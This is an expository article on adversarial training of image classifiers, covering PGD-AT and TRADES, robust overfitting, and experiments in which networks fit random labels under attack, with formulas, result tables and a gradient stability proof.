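# Memorization of adversarial examples during adversarial training

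## Adversarial training, robust overfitting and the meaning of memorization

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Modern classifiers are nearly always neural networks. A good one labels most ordinary photographs correctly, but it can misclassify a copy in which every pixel has changed by an amount too small for a person to notice. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. The limit is called the perturbation budget and is written ε. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image consists of 3,072 colour values, and the customary budget of ε = 8/255 lets an attacker change each value by up to 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

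Adversarial training is the standard defence against adversarial examples. An attack algorithm perturbs the training images, and the network learns to classify the perturbed images correctly. Researchers judge the result by robust accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under attack; robust error is the share it misclassifies. They can measure both on the training images or on test images not used in training, and the results can differ greatly.

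### The two training objectives

The usual form of adversarial training goes back to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the task as a minimization with a maximization inside it. For training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and a network $f_\theta$ with adjustable weights $\theta$, it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

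Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, normally the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The inner maximization keeps the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation $\delta_i$ within the budget that makes the loss largest. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that maximum loss.

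Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), and the whole procedure goes by the name PGD-AT. The attack starts from a random perturbation and repeats one step, usually ten times:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big).$$

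For example, suppose a single colour value is 120, the budget is 8 and the step size α is 2, all on the 0–255 scale. If the random start adds 5, the value becomes 125. If the gradient there is positive, the loss rises as the value rises, so the step adds 2, making the perturbation 7 and the value 127. A second step in the same direction would make the perturbation 9, which exceeds the budget, so clipping (the "projection") reduces it to 8, giving a value of 128. If the first gradient had been negative, the perturbation would have shrunk from 5 to 3. Each step uses only the sign of the gradient and moves all 3,072 values at once. Ten steps of 2 can move a value by 20, which is more than the width of the allowed range from −8 to +8, so the attack can reach any corner of the permitted box from any starting point.

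To test how close PGD comes to the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, but conceded that isolated, much worse perturbations could exist.

The other method that recurs in this literature is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived from a simple split of the robust error. An image counts towards the robust error if the network gets it wrong even without an attack. It also counts if the network gets it right but the image lies so near the decision boundary that a perturbation within the budget can push it across. The first share is the natural error and the second the boundary error, and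 the two add up to the robust error. TRADES gives each its own term:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\{\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\cdot\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\big\|\,f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. This term penalizes any change in the prediction under perturbation, whatever the prediction is. The label appears only in the first term, whereas PGD-AT uses it only in the loss on the perturbed image. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10 with a fairly small network, robust test accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while accuracy on clean test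 images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

Both methods compute new perturbed images at every training step. The program draws a small batch of images (typically 128), attacks them using the network's current weights, updates the weights once and discards the perturbed images. When the same image comes up again, the weights have changed and so has its worst perturbation. Over 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, the network trains on about ten million perturbed images, each used once, so it has no fixed list of adversarial examples to memorize. Only the clean images and their labels stay fixed. To reach a low robust training error, the network has to give the right label over more or less the whole box around each image, since the next attack may land anywhere in it.

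### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, people train for as long as is practical, because the test error of large networks usually keeps improving, or at least gets no worse, even after they reach zero error on their training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this reason does not hold for adversarial training. They trained a Wide ResNet, a common type of large image network, on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT for 200 epochs (an epoch is one pass over the training set), using the ten-step attack and ε = 8/255. As is usual, they cut the learning rate, the size of each weight update, tenfold at epochs 100 and 150.

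Robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8% just after the first learning-rate cut, then fell to an average of 48.6% over the last five epochs, while robust error on the training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. In the table, the best checkpoint is the saved model with the highest robust test accuracy, and the final checkpoint is the model at the end of training. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, CIFAR-100 of small images in a hundred classes, and ImageNet of over a million photographs in a thousand classes.

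| Dataset (budget) | Robust test accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust test accuracy, final checkpoint | Clean test accuracy, best checkpoint | Clean test accuracy, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (8/255) | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (8/255) | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet (4/255) | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

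The ImageNet figures deserve less weight than the others because they come from further training of a model that another group had released, and they varied widely from epoch to epoch. In the other three rows, clean accuracy rises slightly while robust accuracy falls. TRADES splits robust error into natural error and boundary error. For CIFAR-10, natural test error fell from 13.9% to 13.4%, so boundary error must have risen from roughly 29% to 38%. The network still recognized new photographs as well as before, but the attack could make it misclassify more of the ones it had labelled correctly.

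Several ordinary explanations for robust overfitting fail. When Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point for a smaller network using 1,000 held-out training images instead of the test set, they lost only 0.2 points, so the peak was not just a lucky fluctuation. Gentler learning-rate schedules smoothed the curves without removing the decline. Wider networks did better throughout but still declined, and at every width the best checkpoint had a higher robust error on the training set than the final one. With TRADES, robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell, from 55.0% to 49.4%. The only TRADES run that showed no decline combined a small network with a short schedule, which amounts to stopping early.

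A weak training attack does not explain robust overfitting either, because robust overfitting appears under the same attack used in training. Training against a crude one-step attack can lead to a different failure, called catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to defeat only that attack and collapses under PGD. Attacking the training images harder can reveal catastrophic overfitting, but no measurement on the training set reveals robust overfitting.

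The finding also changed how methods ranked at the time. With the same architecture and attack as the TRADES evaluation, plain PGD-AT stopped at its best checkpoint reached 57.7% robust test accuracy, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES. A good part of the apparent progress in methods since 2017 was due to when people stopped training.

### What "memorization" refers to

A model that succeeds on its training images while getting worse on new ones is easily described as memorizing. However, *Memorization in deep learning*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), found no widely adopted definition of memorization and noted that many papers use the word as a synonym for fitting or even for learning. Work on adversarial training uses it for at least three distinct things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

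**Fitting arbitrary labels.** The classic experiment, from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), used ordinary training, without any attack. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks on the result. A version of the Inception network with 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test set, which is chance for ten classes. With the true labels and the same settings, it reached 100% and 85.75%. Training on random labels took only modestly longer. On ImageNet, with a million random labels from a thousand classes, a larger Inception network still fitted 95.2% of them. The paper also shows theoretically that a two-layer network needs only $2n+d$ weights to reproduce any labelling of $n$ points with $d$ coordinates each, which comes to 103,072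 weights for CIFAR-10.

This shows what networks can do, but not what they do when the labels are true and there is a pattern to learn. It also does not explain why the same network then generalizes, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats as a puzzle. The result does not automatically carry over to adversarial training either. In ordinary training on random labels, each image and its label stay the same on every pass, so the network only has to fit a finite list of points. Adversarial training requires the network to fit the arbitrary label throughout a box around each image, which is harder. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) found that networks can manage even this under some training methods.

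**Dependence on the individual example.** A network that labels a training image correctly might have done so anyway, on the strength of similar images. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proposed a score that takes this into account. For a training algorithm $\mathcal{A}$, a training set $S$ and its $i$-th example,

$$\mathrm{mem}(\mathcal{A},S,i)=\Pr_{h\leftarrow\mathcal{A}(S)}\big[h(x_i)=y_i\big]-\Pr_{h\leftarrow\mathcal{A}(S^{\setminus i})}\big[h(x_i)=y_i\big],$$

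where $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without that example, and the probabilities run over the randomness of training, such as the initial weights. Suppose that of 100 networks trained with a certain photograph of a frog in the training set, 97 call it a frog, and that of 100 networks trained without it only 22 do. The score is 0.97 − 0.22 = 0.75. A frog photographed the way frogs usually are might get 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01, although the networks fit it just as well. A random label that a network has fitted perfectly would score about 0.9 on CIFAR-10, since a network that never saw it would still hit on it one time in ten.

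Computing the score directly would take millions of training runs. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) instead estimated it by training 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the images, and comparing, for each image, the networks trained on it with those that were not. About 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. On visual inspection, the high-scoring images were a mixture of mislabelled images, outliers and atypical examples of their class. They were useful for training, since removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The networks' success on 1,462 test images depended markedly on particular training images, and for 1,298 of those it depended on just one.

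Memorization in Feldman's sense can therefore help a network on new data, even though the word is commonly used to mean the opposite of learning. It is less clear whether this benefit persists under attack. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* that memorizing atypical examples improves generalization but weakens adversarial robustness, and that much of the literature fails to distinguish such examples from noise. Feldman's score is also defined on clean images. An adversarial version would measure how much including an example in the training set changes the network's chance of classifying it correctly under attack. Adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training, so thousands of such runs would take a lot of compute.

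**Memorization as a gap between training and test error.** In its loosest sense, memorization means only low error on the training set and much higher error on new data. Robust overfitting is memorization in this sense by definition. Dong and colleagues report robust training accuracies of nearly 100% for both PGD-AT and TRADES on true labels, using the same size of Wide ResNet as Rice and colleagues and no explicit regularization, while robust test accuracies at the end of such training are around 50%. Because the gap is a difference between two averages, it can't be used to identify which images the network fitted in a way that fails to transfer, or to determine whether leaving out any one of them would have changed the prediction on it. A gap can also exist without any decline in test accuracy. The Inception network trained on true labels had a gap of 14 points and respectable test accuracy.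 Showing that the gap involves Feldman's kind of memorization takes further evidence, and showing that this memorization causes the fall in robust test accuracy takes more still.

### Robust and non-robust features

What would a network have to learn in order to be robust on new images as well? The most influential vocabulary for this comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ from an image to a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average over the whole distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of images:

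$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0.$$

It is robust if it stays useful after the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\,y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct class on clean images but not under attack. Suppose one feature responds to the shape of an animal's ears and another to a faint texture, and each has an average agreement of 0.6 with the correct class. If the attacker can shift the ear feature by at most 0.2, its agreement stays at or above 0.4, so it is robust. If the attacker can shift the texture feature by 1.0, its agreement can drop to −0.4, which points to the wrong class. Ordinary training has no basis for favoring the ear feature, because the two are equally informative on clean images.

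Ilyas and colleagues supported this with an experiment. They perturbed each training image slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as something else, relabelled the image with that wrong class, and trained a new network on the results. To a person, the new training set looks entirely mislabelled. Yet the new network did well on the original, correctly labelled test set, so the perturbations must have carried information about the classes.

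The account has its critics. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the way natural image features are, for instance for learning good general representations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit no feature of the data, only blind spots of one particular set of weights, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for in a footnote. These disputes concern how much of adversarial vulnerability non-robust features explain, and they don't affect the definition of a robust feature. That definition measures usefulness as an average over the whole distribution. This matters for memorization because a pattern peculiar to one training image is then not a robust feature, even if it reliably survives an attack on that image.

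Because the attack exploits non-robust features, one can hope that a network trained to minimize the loss under attack will come to rely on robust features, which would also work on new images. Mądry and colleagues offered a stronger guarantee that if the adversarial loss is small, no attack within the budget can succeed, since the loss is defined as the worst over all permitted perturbations. Their formula averages this loss over the distribution of all images, but the training program can only compute a sum over the images it has. A network can make that sum small by relying on robust features, and perhaps also by bending its decision boundary around each training image individually, in a way that depends on that image having been in the training set. Both could produce the same robust training error, so a low error may not show that the model has become robust.

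## Fitting adversarial examples whose labels are random

Training a network on images with random labels tests whether it can fit each image separately, and keep that fit under attack, because no pattern connects the images to their labels. In 2021, Dong and colleagues ran this test with adversarial training, repeating an experiment that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had run with ordinary training. They gave every image in the CIFAR-10 training set a label drawn uniformly from the ten classes and kept it fixed throughout training. About one image in ten drew its true label by chance, but nothing in the images indicates which ones, so what a network learns about one image doesn't help it fit another.

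The network was a WRN-28-10, a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and ten times the basic width. The attack was the usual ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. For TRADES, Dong and colleagues set β to 6, and for the evaluation they replaced its attack with the one from PGD-AT, so both methods were evaluated against the same attack. The first runs used no regularizers, which are techniques for limiting overfitting.

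With random labels, TRADES reached almost 100% accuracy on the training images, with and without an attack, but PGD-AT failed to converge. Both methods reach almost 100% with true labels. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable gradients. A lack of capacity can't be the reason, because TRADES fit the random labels with the same network.

If a photograph of a frog has been randomly labeled "truck", the network classifies it as a truck, even after any change that a ten-step PGD attack can find within the budget. It may classify another frog as a ship just as robustly. The network fits the random labels of about 49,800 of the 50,000 images in this way. The count might be lower under a stronger attack, since ten-step PGD gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. For a smaller network trained by PGD-AT on true labels, Dong and colleagues measured 52.6% robust test accuracy with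 ten-step PGD and 47.7% with AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks. A similar drop here would still leave nearly all of the random labels fitted.

### Two networks with the same training record

Dong and colleagues then trained networks with TRADES on both kinds of labels, using several combinations of three regularizers. Data augmentation randomly crops and mirrors the training images. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, and dropout switches off a random fifth of the network's units at a time. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10.

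| Regularizers | True labels, robust training accuracy | True labels, robust test accuracy | Random labels, clean training accuracy | Random labels, robust training accuracy | Random labels, robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.65% | 37.47% | 99.80% | 99.55% | 0.15% |
| Weight decay | 99.53% | 38.94% | 99.84% | 99.53% | 0.23% |
| Dropout | 99.40% | 39.86% | 99.15% | 92.23% | 0.17% |
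| Weight decay and dropout | 99.20% | 41.64% | 99.38% | 81.57% | 0.19% |
| Data augmentation | 97.03% | 45.37% | 99.36% | 86.10% | 0.24% |
| Data augmentation and weight decay | 97.28% | 49.16% | 99.25% | 69.62% | 0.24% |

In the first row, the two networks differ by only 0.1 percentage points (50 images) in robust training accuracy, but by 37 points in accuracy on test images under attack.

The robust test accuracy of 0.15% is far below the 10% expected from guessing. A network that answered "frog" to every image would have a robust test accuracy of exactly 10%, because no perturbation could change its answer. The network trained on random labels gives varied answers, and about 979 of the 10,000 clean test images (9.79%) are classified correctly by chance. The attack changed the answer on all but about 15 of those. So almost any new image is close enough to a boundary with another class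 for the attack to cross it, although training moved such boundaries away from nearly all of the training images. The network trained on true labels classified 7,753 clean test images correctly, and the attack failed on just under half of them.

Two networks can have almost equal robust training accuracy and still be very different, because that accuracy measures only how they behave in the boxes around the 50,000 training images. With true labels, a weight change that makes the network respond to the outline of a wing lowers the loss on thousands of birds and aeroplanes at once, and it also helps with birds and aeroplanes outside the training set. With random labels, the images that contain wings carry all ten labels in about equal numbers, so responding to wings does not lower the average loss. The network has to find details that single out one image, and those details are either missing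 from new images or appear in new images of the wrong class.

The definition of a feature by Ilyas and colleagues makes the same point in a line. When the label $y$ (+1 or −1) is independent of the image,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[y]\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\big]=0$$

for every function $f$ with mean zero, so no feature is useful, let alone robust. The network trained on random labels reached 99.55% robust training accuracy in a task that has no robust features at all. A high robust training accuracy is therefore no proof that a network relies on robust features. In Feldman's terms, every label that this network fitted is memorized almost by construction.

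### Whether regularizers prevent it

Dong and colleagues concluded that explicit regularizers "do not significantly affect the model's ability to memorize adversarial examples". Their table supports this for clean accuracy, which never drops below 99% on random labels, but the claim is too strong for robust accuracy. Data augmentation lowers robust training accuracy on random labels from 99.55% to 86.10%, and adding weight decay lowers it further, to 69.62%. With true labels, the same two regularizers lower it by only 2.4 points. When both are used, the network fails to fit about 15,000 random labels under attack, compared with about 1,400 true labels.

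Part of this drop may occur because random cropping and mirroring make the task larger. With the usual padding of four pixels, they turn each image into 162 versions, and the network has to fit an arbitrary label throughout a box around each version. Weight decay on its own changes nothing (99.53%), which suggests that it has an effect only once the task is already hard. More training might also have closed some of the gap. The table gives one figure per combination and no spread over repeated runs, so small differences between rows don't mean much.

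The evidence supports a weaker claim, that regularizers make it harder to fit random labels under attack but do not prevent it. A network that robustly fits almost 35,000 arbitrary labels has clearly memorized a great deal. The last row is the relevant one for ordinary practice, because people nearly always train with data augmentation and weight decay, and robust overfitting appears even when both are used.

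Regularizers do not explain why networks trained on true labels generalize as well as they do. TRADES reaches 37.47% robust test accuracy without any, and augmentation and weight decay together add about 12 points. Regularizers do seem to help a network get out of a bad solution. Dong and colleagues trained a network with TRADES on random labels, then continued training it on the true ones. Under plain gradient descent, it ended with lower test accuracy than a network started from random weights. With augmentation, weight decay and momentum (which carries part of each weight update into the next), the two networks reached almost the same test accuracy.

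### Other datasets, networks and budgets

The contrast between the methods also appeared in other set-ups. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, PGD-AT again failed to converge on random labels and TRADES converged, though on SVHN it stopped short of 100%. DenseNet-121 and a deep layer aggregation network gave similar results on CIFAR-10, but the smaller DenseNet probably needs more epochs to reach them. The outcome was also the same when Dong and colleagues limited the overall size of the perturbation to 1.0, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the $\ell_2$ norm), instead of limiting the change to each colour value.

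The size of the perturbation budget matters more. PGD-AT could fit random labels at 1/255, where adversarial training is close to ordinary training, but not at 2/255 or above. TRADES could still fit them at 16/255, twice the usual budget. At 32/255, neither method came near 100% robust training accuracy even with true labels, so a failure at that budget is weak evidence about the effect of random labels.

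All of these networks are convolutional, meaning that they scan an image with small filters. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and learn how much weight each patch should give to the others. Nobody seems to have published the random-label experiment under attack for a vision transformer. The nearest work is a theoretical analysis of simplified transformers by Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026). *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* proves that adversarial training can bring both the robust training loss and the robust error on new data close to zero if the budget is moderate and the signal is strong enough relative to the noise in the data. Experiments on synthetic and real data agree with the theory. A near-perfect fit therefore need not be harmful in a transformer, but the result assumes that the data contain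 a signal to learn, which random labels don't provide.

### Partly random labels

Real datasets contain some wrong labels, but rarely are all their labels wrong, so Dong and colleagues also randomized a fraction of the labels, ranging from none to all. This time they tracked the learning curves while training with data augmentation and weight decay. The gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily with the fraction of random labels, up to the fraction at which training no longer converged.

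During training, test accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the randomly labelled images. The network seems to have first learned the patterns shared by correctly labelled images, and then to have lost accuracy on new images as it fitted the random labels. Other researchers had seen the same order in ordinary training. In adversarial training, however, robust test accuracy also peaks and then declines when no labels are random, which is known as robust overfitting. This similarity led Dong and colleagues to suspect that some true labels act like noise in adversarial training, though the two declines could have different causes.

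PGD-AT worked with moderate label noise but failed when 80% of the labels were random. This failure seems odd. If the random labels come from all ten classes, 28% of the images still have the correct label, compared with 8% for each wrong one, so the correct label is still the most common in every class. A method that could average over images would therefore have ample signal to learn from.

### Complexity measures

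If robust training accuracy can't distinguish a network that has learned robust features from one that has memorized, a complexity measure might. Such a measure is a number computed from the trained network without test data, and a lower value is supposed to go with a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Random labels provide an easy test for these measures, because every network in the table trained on random labels has a larger robust gap (69 to 99 points) than any trained on true labels (48 to 62 points). Dong and colleagues tried four measures on several networks trained with different regularizers.

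Two of the measures depend on the size of the weights. For a network whose layers have weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_m$, they are

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\prod_{i=1}^{m}\|W_i\|_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|W_i\|_1 .$$

The spectral norm $\|W_i\|_2$ is the largest factor by which layer $i$ can stretch the difference between two inputs, so the product limits how far the output can move when the image changes. The second measure adds up the $\ell_1$ norms of the weights. In both, $\gamma$ is a margin computed from the network's outputs, and dividing by it keeps the measure from changing when those outputs are rescaled. The third measure is the curvature of the loss with respect to the image, taken as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. The fourth is how much the adversarial loss changes when the weights move slightly in a random direction. A small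 change means the loss landscape is flat.

The first three complexity measures failed to track the robust gap. By these measures, some networks trained on random labels were less complex than networks trained on true labels, despite having a far larger robust gap. Flatness with respect to the weights was more reliable.

The product of spectral norms fails because it is a worst case over all possible inputs, and it grows quickly with depth. For example, 28 layers that each stretch their input by a factor of at most 1.5 give a limit of about 85,000, regardless of what the network does near actual photographs. Curvature fails because fitting random labels under attack forces the network to be smooth around its training images, so a network that memorizes successfully also has low curvature there. It is less clear why flatness does better. Perhaps tens of thousands of separately fitted boxes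 depend on finely tuned weights, so that a small shift in the weights spoils many of them at once.

This comparison involved few networks, so on its own it is weak evidence against the measures, but much larger studies of ordinary training point the same way. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) computed more than 40 measures for over 10,000 convolutional networks and found that some failed surprisingly while others were promising. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) argued that a good theory should hold in every setting, so a measure should not be judged by its average over many. By that stricter standard, no existing measure predicted whether the gap would grow or shrink better than a coin flip.

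Spectral complexity does appear to reflect how hard the training task is. In *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023), adversarial training of VGG-19 convolutional networks on three image datasets produced a much larger spectral complexity than ordinary training did. But fitting random labels under attack is about as hard as a training task can be, and the measure can still rank the network that memorizes them as the simpler one.

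### From "can memorize" to "does memorize"

Like the earlier experiment in ordinary training, the random-label experiment shows only that networks can memorize. It does not show whether they also memorize true labels, a question Dong and colleagues raised. The runs with partly random labels suggest that networks learn any shared patterns first.

Some evidence suggests that adversarial training memorizes less than ordinary training. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that a ResNet-50 trained without attacks classified 99.98% of its clean training images correctly. When trained against an $\ell_2$ attack, it classified 97.23% correctly with a budget of 0.25 and 86.03% with a budget of 1.0. The paper interprets this as a sign that robust training leaves unfitted some of the label noise that ordinary training fits. Dong and colleagues found that TRADES could fit random labels,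 also with a budget of 1.0. The networks and training settings differ, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they illustrate how a network may fail to fit labels in one set-up that a similar network could fit in another.

The survey by Li and colleagues has evidence for both sides. The training images that ordinary networks classify correctly and adversarially trained networks misclassify tend to be atypical, which fits the idea that adversarial training fails to learn the images a network would have to memorize. But adversarially trained networks also leak more information about their training data, and one explanation the survey gives is that they memorize more of it. Both could be true if the amount of memorization depends on the budget and on how long training lasts.

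Researchers have since looked for memorization in networks trained on the true labels. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives every image a random label in addition to its class and trains an extra output layer to predict it. The layer's accuracy indicates how much the network retains about individual images. That accuracy remained substantial even when training heavily blended pairs of images, a technique meant to reduce memorization. Penalizing this kind of memorization improved a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet under three attacks. This links memorization to vulnerability only loosely, since the penalty may also change other things about the network.

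Two other studies from 2026 come closer to the question by randomizing the labels of selected images only. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, began with 60 ResNet-18 networks, trained by six robust methods with ten random seeds each. Using each network's best checkpoint, they collected the 5,217 CIFAR-10 training images, about a tenth of the training set, that all 60 networks misclassified under attack. They then shuffled the labels of only these images and trained a new ResNet-18 with PGD-AT.

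The network reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on the shuffled images, so PGD-AT can fit random labels after all when they are a small enough share of the total. The curve of robust test accuracy, including its late decline, was indistinguishable from the curve with correct labels. The correct labels of these 5,217 images therefore improved robustness on new images no more than random labels did. When Lee and Chung instead shuffled the same number of labels among images that all 60 networks had classified correctly, robust test accuracy fell markedly. They infer that the network fits the 5,217 images as noise whether their labels are correct or random. The result is consistent with this inference but doesn't quite prove it, because a network could learn something real from the correct labels that doesn't help under attack.

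Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, report a result that points to this possibility. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training, then randomized the labels of the hardest 5,000. Robust test accuracy again followed roughly the same course as with correct labels, whereas randomizing the labels of the easiest 5,000 made it decline throughout training. Clean test accuracy fell in both cases. The correct labels of the hard images evidently helped the network classify new images, but not when those images were attacked.

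The same group also compared networks trained with and without particular images, as in Feldman's score, but left out 5,000 images at a time instead of one. A network trained on all 50,000 images reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the hardest 5,000. A network trained on the other 45,000 scored 0% on them, while accuracy on the easiest 5,000 stayed high when those were left out. The network seems to have memorized the true labels of the hard images in the full sense, since it classified them correctly under attack only if it had trained on them. But the design exaggerates the contrast in two ways. The images were chosen for being hard, so a network that had not trained on them was always likely to fail. Removing 5,000 at once also removes any similar images that might have helped with each of them, whereas Feldman's score removes one image at a time and would leave those in place. Even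 on a generous reading, the result covers a tenth of the training set and doesn't show how the network fits the rest.

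## Why one training method fits random labels and another does not

PGD-AT fails to converge when all the labels are random, but TRADES fits them with the same network. Weights that fit the random labels therefore exist, so PGD-AT fails because its optimization doesn't find them.

Dong and colleagues changed the settings of PGD-AT one at a time to see whether any of them was responsible.

| Setting | What they tried | Did PGD-AT fit the random labels? |
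|---|---|---|
| Network | Two larger Wide ResNets (WRN-34-20 and WRN-70-16) | No |
| Attack | A single gradient step, with and without a random start | No |
| Optimizer | Gradient descent with momentum, Nesterov's variant of it, and Adam | No |
| Learning rate | 0.1 and 0.01, with stepwise and gradual reduction | No |
| Budget | 2/255 and above | No |
| Budget | 1/255 | Yes |

The single-step attacks are weaker than the usual ten-step attack and should make the task easier, but PGD-AT failed with them too. Only a smaller perturbation budget helped, and the threshold of 2/255 is far below the 8/255 at which the method works with true labels.

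### The gradient stability theorem

Gradient descent computes the gradient of the loss at the current weights and takes a short step in the opposite direction. This works well if the gradient changes little over the step. Dong and colleagues proved a limit on how much the gradient of the PGD-AT loss can change.

Take one image $x$ with a fixed label. Let $g(\theta,x)$ be the gradient of its cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights $\theta$, and let $J(\theta)$ be the largest loss within the budget around $x$, which is what PGD-AT minimizes. The theorem assumes that, for fixed weights, changing the image changes the gradient by at most $K$ times the size of the change:

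$$\|g(\theta,x')-g(\theta,x)\|_2\le K\,\|x'-x\|.$$

Then, for any two settings of the weights,

$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)\|_2\ \le\ \|g(\theta_1,x)-g(\theta_2,x)\|_2+2\epsilon K.$$

The proof relies on Danskin's theorem, a classical result that Mądry and colleagues had used to justify adversarial training. By this theorem, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient at the worst-case image. If $x_1'$ is the worst-case image for $\theta_1$ and $x_2'$ the one for $\theta_2$, then $\nabla J(\theta_1)=g(\theta_1,x_1')$ and $\nabla J(\theta_2)=g(\theta_2,x_2')$. Adding and subtracting the gradients at the clean image gives

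$$\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)=\big[g(\theta_1,x_1')-g(\theta_1,x)\big]+\big[g(\theta_1,x)-g(\theta_2,x)\big]+\big[g(\theta_2,x)-g(\theta_2,x_2')\big].$$

The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, by the triangle inequality. The first and last brackets are each the difference between the gradients at two images at most ε apart, under the same weights, so each has length at most $\epsilon K$. The middle bracket is the change in the clean gradient.

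When the two settings of the weights are very close, the middle bracket is close to zero, and the outer two cancel if the worst-case image has not moved. If the image has jumped to another part of the box, they may not cancel, and the gradient can jump however small the change in the weights. The term $2\epsilon K$ allows for this jump.

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, had proved a similar bound and illustrated it with a model that has one weight $\theta$, one input $x=1$ and the loss $\log(1+e^{\theta x})$. The attacker does the most damage by raising the input to $1+\epsilon$ when $\theta$ is positive and lowering it to $1-\epsilon$ when $\theta$ is negative. Near $\theta=0$, the gradient is half the input, so with $\epsilon=0.6$ it jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 as the weight crosses zero. Without an attack, it is 0.5 on both sides. Since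 $K$ is 0.5 near zero, the jump equals $2\epsilon K=0.6$, the largest the theorem allows.

With ε = 1.2, the gradient jumps from −0.1 to 1.1. The loss now rises on both sides of zero, so training pushes the weight back to zero, where the model gives the same output for every input. Liu and colleagues proved that linear classifiers always end up this way if the budget is large enough. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but they also observed some networks getting stuck at a constant output.

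When the weight is exactly zero, every permitted input gives the same loss. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) explains that the worst-case loss is guaranteed to have an ordinary gradient only where the worst perturbation is unique. When several inputs tie, a step based on one of them can increase the worst-case loss, a problem that *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) discusses for language models. In the example with ε = 1.2, if the attack returned the input −0.2, the training step would raise the weight and increase the loss at 2.2.

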